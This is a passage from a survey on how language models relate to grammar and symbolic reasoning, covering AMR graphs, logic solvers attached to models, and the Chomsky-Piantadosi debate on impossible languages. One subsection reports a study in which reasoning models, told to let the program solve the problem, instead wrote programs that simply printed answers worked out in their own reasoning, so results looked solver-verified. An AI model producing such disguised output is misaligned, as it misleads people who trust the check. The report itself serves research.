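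Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that such a network only implements a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, defend Smolensky's older view that networks come close to symbol systems without fully becoming them. They point out that a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit, while the network did so for 90.3% of them. The failed edits are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because edits could also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly.

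The main limitation is that people who already knew the tasks wrote the roles. The roles for arithmetic even record which operators have appeared so far, because multiplication comes before addition. A good fit shows that the formula captures what the network needs for the task, but the formula may also contain distinctions that the network doesn't make. For instance, roles counted from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left perfectly well. The formula describes how a network stores a sentence, but not how it builds that representation or which rules it then applies. With roles for word position, the formula would assign a vector to "cat the the chased dog" as readily as to a grammatical sentence, so it is closer to a parse than to a grammar.

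In 2020 Paul Soulos and colleagues used a version of the method that learns the roles automatically to analyze a small network trained on SCAN. McCoy and colleagues expect ordinary text to require a similar approach, because nobody can list the right roles for it in advance.

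## Meaning graphs, logic and solvers attached to language models, 2020 to 2026

The experiments with GPT-OSS suggest that a language model's vectors already record who did what to whom. If so, spelling out this information for the model may add little. Researchers have tested this by giving models a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the sentence. Others use symbols later, by having the model translate a problem into logic or code, which a separate program uses to find the answer.

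### A graph next to the sentence

Most of the experiments with graphs use Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). Mansouri (2025), in *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation*, describes it as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labelled edges are the relations between them. For "The dog wants to chase the cat", the usual way of writing the graph as text is:

```
(w / want-01
     :ARG0 (d / dog)
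     :ARG1 (c / chase-01
                :ARG0 d
                :ARG1 (k / cat)))
```

The graph describes an act of wanting, w. A dog, d, wants an act of chasing, c, in which the same dog is the chaser and a cat, k, is the target. The ending "-01" marks one sense of the verb, as listed in a dictionary of verbs and their roles.

"The dog wanted to chase cats" has the same graph, because AMR leaves out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural. This is useful when only the events matter, but it can lose meaning. For example, "Only John ate the apple" and "John only ate the apple" share a graph. By 2020 people had written AMR graphs for about 59,000 English sentences, and parsers trained on these can produce graphs for new text.

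Earlier systems gained from such graphs in paraphrase detection, translation, event extraction and other tasks. Their developers had trained them to use the graphs. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations*, tested whether GPT-4 would benefit without any such training. They put an automatically produced AMR graph into the prompt after each sentence:

| Task | Sentence only | Change with AMR |
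|---|---|---|
| Detecting paraphrases | 78.25 | -3.04 |
| Translating English into German | 27.52 | -0.83 |
| Detecting logical fallacies | 55.61 | -0.49 |
| Extracting events from medical texts | 39.65 | -3.87 |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 |

On paraphrases, adding the graphs corrected 16% of GPT-4's answers and made 20% wrong. Jin and colleagues found it difficult to predict which sentences would benefit, but idioms were one source of trouble. The graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans" contains a song and a swan, so it looks more like the graph for "Her bird song disappointed her fans" than the one for "Her final performance disappointed her fans".

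### The gain that disappeared

GPT-4 might have done better with some training on graphs. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues (not the group that studied scaffolds) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a mixture of plain sentences and sentences with graphs, and reported gains of up to 12 points.

Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026), in *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, tried to reproduce this result. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the experiment for nine of the ten tasks and added a second model of the same size, Qwen3. They trained each model once on all the tasks together and once on each task separately, which gave 36 comparisons between text alone and text with AMR. Only two differences were statistically significant, one favouring AMR on database queries and the other favouring text alone on entailment. At the usual 5%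 threshold, about two of the 36 comparisons would be significant by chance even if AMR had no effect.

The scores for Llama 3.1, trained on all tasks together, show where the earlier gain came from:

| Task | 2025, text only | 2025, with graphs | 2026, text only | 2026, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Paraphrases | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
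| Database queries | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

The 2025 figures with graphs are averages over AMR and two other kinds of meaning representation. The main problem is the score of 35.5 in the first column. The entailment task has three possible answers, so this is barely better than guessing, while the much older BERT gets about 91% right. The graphs had apparently helped a model that had hardly learned the task, and they gave no improvement once the model was properly trained.

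The models had little room to improve on entailment and paraphrases, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried four tasks with longer texts, including summaries of news articles and questions about logical arguments. AMR brought no consistent gain there either. Training the models beforehand to turn graphs back into sentences didn't help.

They also tested whether AMR tells a model anything it can't already get from the sentence. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the relations in 178 graphs in short English statements. If a graph makes those relations clearer, a model that has seen it should find the description easier to predict, and its perplexity should fall. As a control, they gave the model a list of the graph's concepts with all the relations removed. For the models before fine-tuning, the perplexities were:

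| What the model had seen | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 4.42 | 19.11 |
| Sentence and AMR graph | 3.64 | 14.91 |
| Sentence and list of concepts | 3.72 | 14.34 |

The graph made the description more predictable, but the list of concepts alone did so about equally well. The relations, which are the point of AMR, therefore contributed very little to the improvement. The main experiments covered only models with eight billion weights, and errors by the AMR parser may have hidden a small benefit from the relations.

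Long dialogues are a partial exception. Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, asked Llama 3.1 to summarize conversations and measured how similar its summaries were to ones written by people. Adding AMR raised the score from 66% to 76% when the prompt contained no examples, but only from 75% to 76% after the model was fine-tuned on the task. Two other models did not show similar gains. The graph may have helped Llama mainly by making up for its lack of training on the task.

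### From English to a proof

The other approach gives the language model a narrower job. Suppose that no cat chases a dog, that Tom is a cat and that Rex is a dog. Does Tom chase Rex? The model translates the premises and the question into first-order logic, where ¬ means "not":

```
No cat chases a dog.    ∀x∀y((cat(x) ∧ dog(y)) → ¬chases(x, y))
Tom is a cat.           cat(Tom)
Rex is a dog.           dog(Rex)
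Does Tom chase Rex?     chases(Tom, Rex)
```

A theorem prover first tries to derive chases(Tom, Rex) from the premises and fails. It then tries to derive the opposite:

```
put Tom for x and Rex for y     (cat(Tom) ∧ dog(Rex)) → ¬chases(Tom, Rex)
both conditions are premises    cat(Tom), dog(Rex)
so the conclusion follows       ¬chases(Tom, Rex)
```

The answer is therefore no. If the prover could derive neither formula, the answer would be "uncertain".

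Two systems from 2023 made this approach popular. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, can use several kinds of solver. When the solver reports an error, the language model gets the message and tries again. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, always uses first-order logic. It has the model produce several translations, runs the prover on each and takes the most common answer. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) credits both with more reliable deduction than reasoning in text alone, provided the model can write formulas the solver can run.

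### What the translation leaves out

If the third premise is instead "Rex is a poodle", anyone who knows what a poodle is will still answer no. But a literal translation gives poodle(Rex), and no other formula connects poodles with dogs. The prover therefore can't use the rule about cats and dogs, and it returns "uncertain". It needs one more premise, ∀x(poodle(x) → dog(x)), which the text omits because readers already know it. A language model that reasons in English can use this knowledge without writing it down.

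He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found both the strength and the weakness of solvers in tests of GPT-4o. The strength appeared on logic-grid puzzles, where the clues state everything needed. One of their examples has three houses in a row. Each house has a resident, a lunch and a favourite colour, and the five clues become five equations about house numbers:

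```
Red and yellow are neighbours.                     |red - yellow| = 1
The spaghetti eater loves yellow.                  spaghetti = yellow
The pizza lover lives next to red.                 |pizza - red| = 1
Peter is directly left of the spaghetti eater.     Peter = spaghetti - 1
The spaghetti eater is Eric.                       spaghetti = Eric
```

A constraint solver searches for numbers that satisfy all of these and never put two residents, two lunches or two colours in the same house. Here it finds Arnold in house 1 with pizza, Peter in house 2 with red, and Eric in house 3 with spaghetti and yellow. Three houses with three features allow only 216 arrangements, but six houses with six features allow about 10^17. A solver can try a value and go back whenever it reaches a contradiction. When GPT-4o reasoned in text, it tended to make one deduction after another instead, and it solved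 28.2% of the puzzles. It solved 71.7% when it wrote code for a constraint solver.

The result was the reverse on questions about whether a statement follows from a set of facts in ordinary English. GPT-4o answered 81.8% correctly by reasoning in text, but only 27.4% when it translated the facts into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. He and Wang blame the lower score on unstated rules like the one about poodles, complicated clauses, and words like "necessarily" and "possibly".

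The two results are not directly comparable, because the puzzle prompt included a worked example that turned each sentence into one line of code, and the entailment prompt did not. Without the example, constraint code scored only 38.1% on the puzzles, and Prolog scored 28.9%, barely better than ordinary reasoning. A better prompt might therefore have recovered some of the loss on entailment. But the prompt is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Prolog without an example roughly matched ordinary reasoning on the puzzles and fell 54 points behind it on entailment.

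### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Later tests mostly found the same pattern with smaller differences. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o choose among four solvers. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five newer models, most of them small, fast versions such as GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both used ProofWriter, which states every rule in simple artificial English, and FOLIO, where experts wrote the problems in more varied English.

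| Test | Models | Without a solver | Translation and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles | GPT-4o | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| Entailment from facts | GPT-4o | 81.8 | 27.4 |
| ProofWriter | GPT-4o | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| FOLIO | GPT-4o | 76.0 | 69.1 |
| ProofWriter | Five newer models | 87.0 | 97.2 |
| ProverQA, long proofs | Five newer models | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| FOLIO | Five newer models | 80.9 | 77.5 |

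For GPT-4o on ProofWriter and FOLIO, the figures without a solver are the best results from several prompts that each named the type of reasoning needed. The other figures without a solver are for step-by-step reasoning in text. In both generations of models, using a solver gave higher scores on ProofWriter and lower scores on FOLIO, but the gap on ProofWriter shrank from 34 points to 10. The results also depend on the details of the system. When Canoğlu and Qara ran Logic-LM on the newer models, it scored 83.1% on FOLIO, higher than step-by-step reasoning, and 81.6% on ProofWriter, lower than step-by-step reasoning.

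Small models can fail at the translation. With the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1, Xu and colleagues' system answered 8.0% of a mixed set of problems correctly, while the same model without solvers answered 48.7%. Fine-tuning the model on translations by GPT-4o raised the system's score to 41.0%.

Canoğlu and Qara got their best results by checking the language model's reasoning one step at a time instead of translating the whole problem at once. The model writes a proof in English, listing the earlier statements that each step relies on, and gives an answer. A theorem prover then checks each step separately and discards any that it can't confirm. If the model answered "true" or "false", that answer stands. If it answered "uncertain", the prover tries to derive the statement being tested, or its opposite, from the premises and the confirmed steps. Suppose the statement is "Tom chases Rex",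 and the model wrote "Rex is a dog, so Tom doesn't chase him" but answered "uncertain". If the prover confirms that step, it can correct the answer to "false".

This raised accuracy on ProverQA from 65.0% for the models' own answers to 78.8%. On FOLIO the method reached 88.4%, 5.3 points ahead of Logic-LM, the next best system. Across all the tests, the prover corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct ones wrong. The method suits these models because they were often too cautious to answer "true" or "false". It can't correct a wrong "true" or "false", because the prover never changes those answers.

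Solvers have been less helpful for practical planning problems. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) had six models, of which GPT-5 was the strongest, schedule meetings, plan trips and solve logic-grid puzzles. Each model either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer. Writing a program gave worse results in about two thirds of the 24 combinations of model and task. The most common cause was a wrong constraint, such as one that had somebody free until 16:00 instead of 18:00. A solver can't detect this error because the wrong constraint is still valid code.

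Large searches are still hard for the strongest models. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200 extremely hard Sudoku puzzles in April 2026. It also reports that by October newer models solved many of them, but Claude Opus 5.5 still ran out of space for its answer on 14 of 50. A conventional Sudoku program solves such puzzles almost instantly. Because Sudoku involves hardly any language, these results are a reason to use solvers for search rather than for understanding text.

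### Programs that already contain the answer

A program run by a solver should also be easier to check than a page of reasoning. But the earlier experiments with neural modules showed that a step may not perform the operation it is named for, and programs written by language models can have a similar problem.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 cases in which one of three reasoning models had to write a program to solve a puzzle or planning problem. The prompt told the model to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases the model tried out solutions in its reasoning before it wrote the program. These attempts took up 24% of all its reasoning.

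Usually this effort was wasted, because the program then worked out the answer again. But 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the model's reasoning, and 47 of these just printed it. The output of such a program looks like a solver's, but nothing guarantees that it is correct. Among the programs of this kind that could be checked, all 26 were correct where the model's reasoning had reached the right answer, and all 19 were wrong where it had reached a wrong one. Anyone checking only the answers would therefore mistake the 26 correct programs for successes of the solver.

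Telling the model not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the numbers and other values removed 97% of it without lowering accuracy. The model wrote its program with placeholders, and the program received the real values when it ran, so it couldn't contain an answer the model had worked out beforehand.

Errors can also occur after the solver has finished. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a system in which one language model passed logic-grid puzzles to another that operated a solver. In two runs on a set of 1,000 puzzles, the first model miscopied the solver's correct table into its answer 91 times in one run and 66 times in the other.

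### Testing formulas with a theorem prover

Researchers also need a good way to score the translations themselves. Exact match is too strict, and the usual alternative for meaning graphs is to count the small facts two graphs share. The graph for "The dog chased the ball" contains five: there is a chase, a dog and a ball, the dog is the chaser, and the ball is the thing it chases. In Mansouri's example, a parser produces the graph for "The canine chased the toy", which shares three of the five and scores 0.6. The graph for "The ball chased the dog" also shares three, so it scores the same as a fairly close paraphrase.

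Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025), in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, used a theorem prover instead. They counted a predicted formula as correct if the prover could derive it from the reference formula and the reference formula from it. Order and variable names then make no difference, but a swapped subject and object does. They compared all three measures on English descriptions of everyday scenes:

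| System | Exact match | Equivalent according to the prover | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with five examples | 31.8 | 51.4 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 32.8 | 49.3 | 81.6 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 67.4 | 68.9 | 88.0 |

Exact match marked many of GPT-5's correct formulas as wrong, while the overlap score greatly overstated the quality of its translations. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on overlap but slightly lower when the prover checked the formulas.

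Many of the errors that overlap misses would matter in an argument. For "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", T5 produced a formula that puts the man on the bench but leaves out where the woman is sitting. A prover given this formula couldn't conclude that a woman is on a bench. Other errors are closer to differences in notation, such as "loud" where the reference has "loudly". These count against GPT-5 in particular, since it had only five examples to infer the naming conventions from. Funakura and colleagues also set it to reason as little as possible. For both reasons, its score of 51.4% probably understates how well it understood the sentences.

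The method also depends on correct reference formulas. A CCG parser produced these, and Funakura and colleagues kept only the ones that led a prover to judge correctly whether one sentence entailed or contradicted another. This check removes many bad formulas, but it misses errors that don't affect the one judgement used to test a formula.

### Allowing only well-formed output

A formal grammar can prevent one kind of translation error completely. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the formula as the language model writes it and works out which tokens the grammar allows next. The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the model has written "chased(dog," and the grammar requires a name at this point:

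```
next token       cat     the     dog     anything else
model alone      0.40    0.35    0.10    0.15
with grammar     0.80    0       0.20    0
```

This method restores the guarantee of well-formed output that parsing lost when networks began to write trees and formulas as strings. In 2021 Torsten Scholak and colleagues used a related method to generate database queries, and far fewer queries failed to run. Many companies that sell access to language models now offer a version of the method for structured data. Canoğlu and Qara used such output modes where they could, and only 2 of 4,085 proofs still had an invalid format after one retry.

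However, the grammar ensures only that a formula is well formed, not that it matches the sentence's meaning, and chased(cat, dog) is as well formed as chased(dog, cat). In Funakura's experiment, the prover accepted only about half of GPT-5's formulas, but 99% were already well formed, so a grammar could have corrected at most 1%. Weaker models have more to gain from a grammar. The smallest version of T5 wrote an ill-formed formula for 24% of sentences when using a more complicated notation, and invalid translations caused most of the failures of the small models that Xu and colleagues tested.

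### A grammar applied afterwards

Pareschi's CCG parser applies a grammar to text that a language model has already written, and it found logical forms for nearly all of its test sentences. This high coverage depended on the hand-written rules that turn categories into meanings. With an older set of rules and the same parse trees, only 40.3% of the sentences got a logical form, mainly because the older rules mishandled commas, hyphens and possessives.

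This extra layer is meant to break text into claims that a program could check. The grammar accepts "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa", since "Aztec" combines with "god" just as "Greek" does. But the sentence's logical form includes the claim that Zeus is Aztec, which a database of mythology would contradict. Pareschi found that about 81% of the simple properties in a sentence, such as Zeus being Aztec, were complete before its last word, so a program might catch some errors while the model is still writing. Nobody has yet tested whether such a checker would find false statements better than existing methods.

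Combining language models with exact checking has worked best in mathematics. In 2026 language models write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a model can keep trying until it finds a proof that works. Models have also become good at translating mathematical statements into formal ones, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that general models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did this better than the leading open models. Mathematicians state their assumptions and define their terms, so a translation has far fewer unstated premises to miss than a translation of ordinary English. But the checker can't confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Pareschi sees this problem in a dispute over the Lean version of an announced proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

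## What language models show about grammar and symbols, 2023 to 2026

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, linguists have argued about whether a program that learns English from text provides any evidence about how people learn and know a language. The arguments of the 1950s and 1988 have returned, but neural networks can now write fluent English.

### Chomsky's argument from impossible languages

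Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an article for the New York Times, argued that such programs are useful tools at best. Their main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can learn only certain kinds of language, because an inborn universal grammar limits them.
2. A theory of human language has to explain this limit.
3. Programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".
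4. So these programs explain nothing about human language, however well they write.

An impossible language, in this sense, has rules that no human language uses and that, in Chomsky's view, no child could acquire in the normal way. The usual examples involve counting. In English, the position of "not" depends on the sentence's structure. An impossible version might always put it after the third word, giving "The dog chased not the cat" and "The old dog not chased the cat".

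Chomsky and colleagues reported no experiment to support the third premise, but they did suggest that a program might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means John ate something. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi replied that current models get this sentence right. That counts against the example but doesn't refute the argument, since a system could read every English sentence correctly and still learn impossible languages as easily as human ones.

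### Piantadosi's reply

Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, which first circulated in 2023, turned the success of the models against Chomsky:

1. Chomsky's tradition holds that nobody could learn a grammar from examples without inborn constraints specific to language.
2. Language models start without those constraints and learn most of English grammar by predicting words.
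3. So the constraints are not necessary.
4. The models also capture what people say and accept better than any generative grammar does, so they are better theories of language.

The third step needs only one counterexample. The fourth is more ambitious, because it treats a trained network as a theory. Piantadosi defends this with an analogy from physics. Suppose somebody doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with its square, and writes one equation that covers both possibilities:

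```
force = α × 1/r + (1 - α) × 1/r²

measured at r = 1:   1
measured at r = 2:   0.25

α × 0.5 + (1 - α) × 0.25 = 0.25,   so α = 0
```

Fitting α to the measurements selects the second theory. In Piantadosi's view, training a language model also selects a theory, by fitting billions of numbers, but nobody can easily tell which one. He agrees that researchers have not finished working this out.

Jon Rawski and a coauthor objected that this reasoning is invalid, because a system can behave like a person without working like one. Piantadosi answered that scientific arguments are rarely deductive and that a successful prediction still makes a theory more likely. He is right about science in general, but the strength of such evidence depends on how many other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, and developers trained these networks specifically to reproduce human text.

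### Replies from generative linguists

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that children become fluent after several orders of magnitude less language than a large model receives. Roni Katzir has developed a similar objection:

1. A model of human learning should know roughly what people know after the same amount of language.
2. Language models need far more and still miss some rules that English speakers know.
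3. So they don't learn as people do.

One such rule concerns gaps in joined clauses. "The cat that the dog chased and that the rat bit died" is fine, because the cat is the missing object of both "chased" and "bit". "The cat that the dog chased and that the rat bit the mouse died" is not, because only one of the joined clauses has a gap. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Katzir tested four models on this pattern in 2022, and all four failed. A later model's success would not answer the objection if that model had needed even more text. Piantadosi accepts that models receive at least a few thousand times as much language as children, but expects the difference to shrink.

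Others objected to calling a model a theory at all. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, summarizes replies by Luigi Rizzi and other generative linguists. They held that a theory must let people follow the steps from its principles to its predictions, which a trained network does not. Chesi also credits Rizzi with the idea that the models' success supports several generative intuitions, because that success depends on particular assumptions in the networks' design. The two replies are hard to reconcile, because it is difficult to know whose intuitions a network's success supports if nobody can tell why it succeeds.

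Chesi, who works in Chomsky's tradition, is more sympathetic to the models than most of the linguists in that exchange. Chesi's earlier article, *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), called Piantadosi's attack "ruthless, but generative linguists deserve it". Chesi also points out that many critics wrongly target the trained model. A trained model is comparable to an adult's knowledge of one language, which no linguist would call a theory of how children learn. The network's design before training is a better candidate for a theory, because it determines what the network learns easily. Researchers can test such a theory by training the same design on different languages.

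### GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, put Chomsky's third premise to this kind of test. They altered a collection of English text in various ways and trained new copies of the smallest GPT-2 on each version. For "The dog chases the cat in the garden", some of the results would be:

```
odd places first, then even    the chases cat the dog the in garden
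end reversed after a marker    the dog chases R garden the in cat the
everything reversed            garden the in cat the R chases dog the
marker next to the verb        the dog chase S the cat in the garden
marker four words later        the dog chase the cat in the S garden
```

R appears at a random place in the sentence, and S shows that the verb is singular. The fourth line is ordinary English with the ending written separately, and is the comparison for the fifth. Other versions shuffled the words at random, shuffled them within short stretches, or used one fixed rearrangement for all sentences of the same length.

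The experiments measured perplexity repeatedly during training, using new text in the same altered language. The versions closest to English had the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Random shuffling was by far the hardest to learn, while reversal and the displaced marker made only a small difference. The claim of "equal facility" was therefore wrong for this model and these languages, although it was nearly right for some of them.

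The result for random shuffling is the least informative. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the impossible languages that models find hard are simply more complex or random. A calculation shows how much randomness alone can do. English allows four sensible orders of the words in "Every dog chased a cat", since the animals and "every" and "a" can each change places. If these are equally likely, even a perfect learner does worse on the shuffled version:

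```
English     4 orders       error from the order    ln 4    =  1.4
shuffled    120 orders     error from the order    ln 120  =  4.8

extra error per word       (4.8 - 1.4) / 5  =  0.68
effect on perplexity       e^0.68           =  about twice as high
```

Reversal is different because it loses no information. Reversing the sentence again restores the original, so a perfect learner would give both the same probability. If GPT-2 does worse on reversed English, the cause must be something in how it learns.

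The displaced marker comes closest to Chomsky's examples, because its rule counts words. But Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025 that the comparison changes two things at once. The marker in the normal version follows the verb directly, while the one in the impossible version follows a count and is also further away. A fairer opponent for counting would be a rule that moves the marker just as freely but refers to phrases, such as "put it after the object":

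```
after the object         the dog chase the cat S in the garden
four words after         the dog chase the cat in the S garden
```

Without that comparison, the GPT-2 result may only show that the model learns better when related words are close together. Human languages tend to keep such words close, so this preference suits them. But it differs from the preference Chomsky had in mind, which was for rules based on phrases over rules based on counting.

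### Other languages and other networks

Two studies from 2025 extended the experiment beyond English, with different results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on twelve languages and found that it could mostly tell each one from its impossible versions. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested English and eight other languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with a wider set of alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and the altered one about equally easily.

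In both studies, no perplexity score separates all the real languages from all the altered ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because perplexity also depends on features such as word endings and on how the program cuts words into tokens, so a real language can score worse than an altered version of another. Comparing a language with altered versions of itself is more informative, but the results seem to depend on which alterations the researchers choose.

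The type of network may matter too. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 and LSTMs on English, on reversed English and on a version that places "not" according to whether the sentence has an odd or even number of words. GPT-2's final error on reversed text was up to 2.25 times its error on English. The odd-or-even rule made learning clearly harder on short artificial sentences but had little effect on ordinary text. The LSTMs' results differed little across the versions. Each condition had only one training run, so these results are suggestive at most. They fit a 2020 experiment in which Mitchell and Bowers found that recurrent networks learned agreement in unnatural languages too. Chomsky's premise may be closer to the truth for the older networks than for the transformers he was writing about.

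*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) compared the probabilities that four models gave to ungrammatical sentences and to grammatical sentences with odd meanings. The models consistently gave the odd sentences lower probabilities. Low probability is therefore a poor sign that a sentence breaks a rule of grammar, much as Chomsky argued with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". This result doesn't affect comparisons of how fast networks learn whole languages, but the paper also criticizes Kallini's ranking of those languages from less to more impossible as arbitrary.

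Researchers have tested the premise about people less than the one about machines. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and some invented ones, such as a fixed position for the negative word. The participants learned both kinds at a similar rate and with similar accuracy, but brain scans showed that activity in a region associated with language increased only when they learned the real rules. The participants were adults learning a few rules of a foreign language, and it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible one. The main evidence for the limit is that no known language has such rules, but this could also have other causes, such as what makes a language convenient to use.

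In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) prefer to use such experiments to find out which biases help a learner, rather than to pass or fail the models. This is a more productive use, because it has not been clearly shown that people pass the test.

### Learning from as much text as a child

Millière argues that language models can constrain theories of how children learn if researchers control what the models learn from. The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, does this by limiting training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. The organizers' training text includes speech to children, film subtitles and simple books.

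On BLiMP, the 2023 winner scored about 85% after training on 100 million words. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights and about two trillion tokens of training, scored 84%. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, which learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, reached about 86% with 100 million words and 81% with 10 million. Individual people score 88.6%. Models therefore don't need most of the extra data they get, compared with children, to learn the kinds of grammar that BLiMP covers. Piantadosi had cited earlier evidence for this, and suggested that large models use the rest of their text mainly to learn about the world.

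The winners still had advantages that children lack. The 2023 winner went through its 100 million words hundreds of times, and in 2024 the organizers found that entries that used more computation generally did better. From 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

The competition also tested what helps a learner. Elman's networks of the early 1990s had needed simple sentences first, and many entrants in 2023 tried ordering the text by difficulty, mostly without success. The biggest gains came from changes to the network and its training that were unrelated to any particular theory of grammar. In 2024 Chesi entered a model with a built-in operation for combining two words, modelled on what generative linguists call Merge. It barely reached the organizers' baseline on BLiMP. Chesi was somewhat encouraged by how consistent the model was, because within each type of sentence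 it chose the same member of the pair more than 80% of the time, whether that was the grammatical or the ungrammatical one. A model that is right 90% of the time on half the types and 10% on the other half has learned something, even though its average is 50%, but it has not learned English grammar for the types where it prefers the ungrammatical sentence.

BLiMP also leaves open whether a network has learned the rule that linguists have in mind. Chomsky's standard example is the yes/no question:

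```
statement               the dog that is barking is hungry
move the main "is"      is the dog that is barking hungry
move the first "is"     is the dog that barking is hungry
```

For "The dog is hungry", both rules give the right question, so a learner can't tell from simple examples which one is correct. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on speech to children, and both behaved more as if they had learned to move the first "is". In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used an artificial set of statements and questions on which earlier networks had learned the wrong rule. They trained transformers to predict every word instead of only the words of the question, and these networks learned the correct rule. Together, the two studies suggest that a network needs no built-in tree to learn a rule based on phrases instead of word order, but that the data and training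 method matter a great deal. Nobody has shown that ordinary speech to children is enough for a network to learn the correct rule.

### Futrell and Mahowald's middle position

In 2025 the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, both coauthors of Kallini's experiment, proposed that linguists should use language models without expecting them to replace linguistic theory. The journal invited commentaries and received 25, which Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, an accepted reply dated April 1, 2026. They still hold that the linguistics literature has the best description of what people know about grammar. But they argue that the models should change ideas about learning, because the models are evidence against the view that a learner needs strict constraints that apply only to language. In their view, softer preferences can be enough, and some,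 such as keeping related words close, may help with many other tasks.

Much of their reply disputes the inference that language models can represent only strings because they learn from strings of words. Children hear only a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Probabilities don't rule out structure either, since a probabilistic context-free grammar has both. Experiments that change a model's internal vectors provide better evidence than this kind of argument, and they find grammatical structure, though it is often incomplete.

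The commentators criticized the authors from both sides. Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz called their centrism "an illusion" that would leave little for linguists to do. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thought critics were asking models for the wrong skills. One study had faulted models for failing to draw a syntactic tree in the style of Chomsky's current theory. Lupyan's five-year-old can't do that either, but uses language very well. This is a good reply to that test, but it doesn't answer Katzir's objection, which concerns the sentences people accept.

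Philip Resnik raised a harder problem when he asked why, if aliens learned to write English by reading everything ever written, their brains should work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer that the aliens would still be worth studying, just as scientists who were dolphins could learn about hunting from sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields instead of by echoes. With this comparison they concede much of Resnik's point, because dolphins that studied only sharks would never discover echolocation.

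R. Thomas McCoy, whose formula for the vectors of GPT-OSS includes roles like subject and object, suggested that networks may succeed because they have learned the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald would count that as a striking victory for those linguists. For now, they give more credit to the connectionists and others who expected learning from word patterns to work. That seems a fair judgement about who predicted the success, but it doesn't settle which theory best describes what the networks learned.

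They also warn against treating current failures as permanent, citing the sound triples of the 1986 past-tense network as a failure that wasn't permanent. However, improvements that haven't happened yet are not evidence either.

### What counts as an explanation

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that both extremes confuse two kinds of explanation. A how-possibly explanation shows one way something could happen, while a how-actually explanation identifies what makes it happen. In the 1970s, for example, Thomas Schelling showed with a simple model that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if residents have only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, but it did not show what had caused segregation in any real city.

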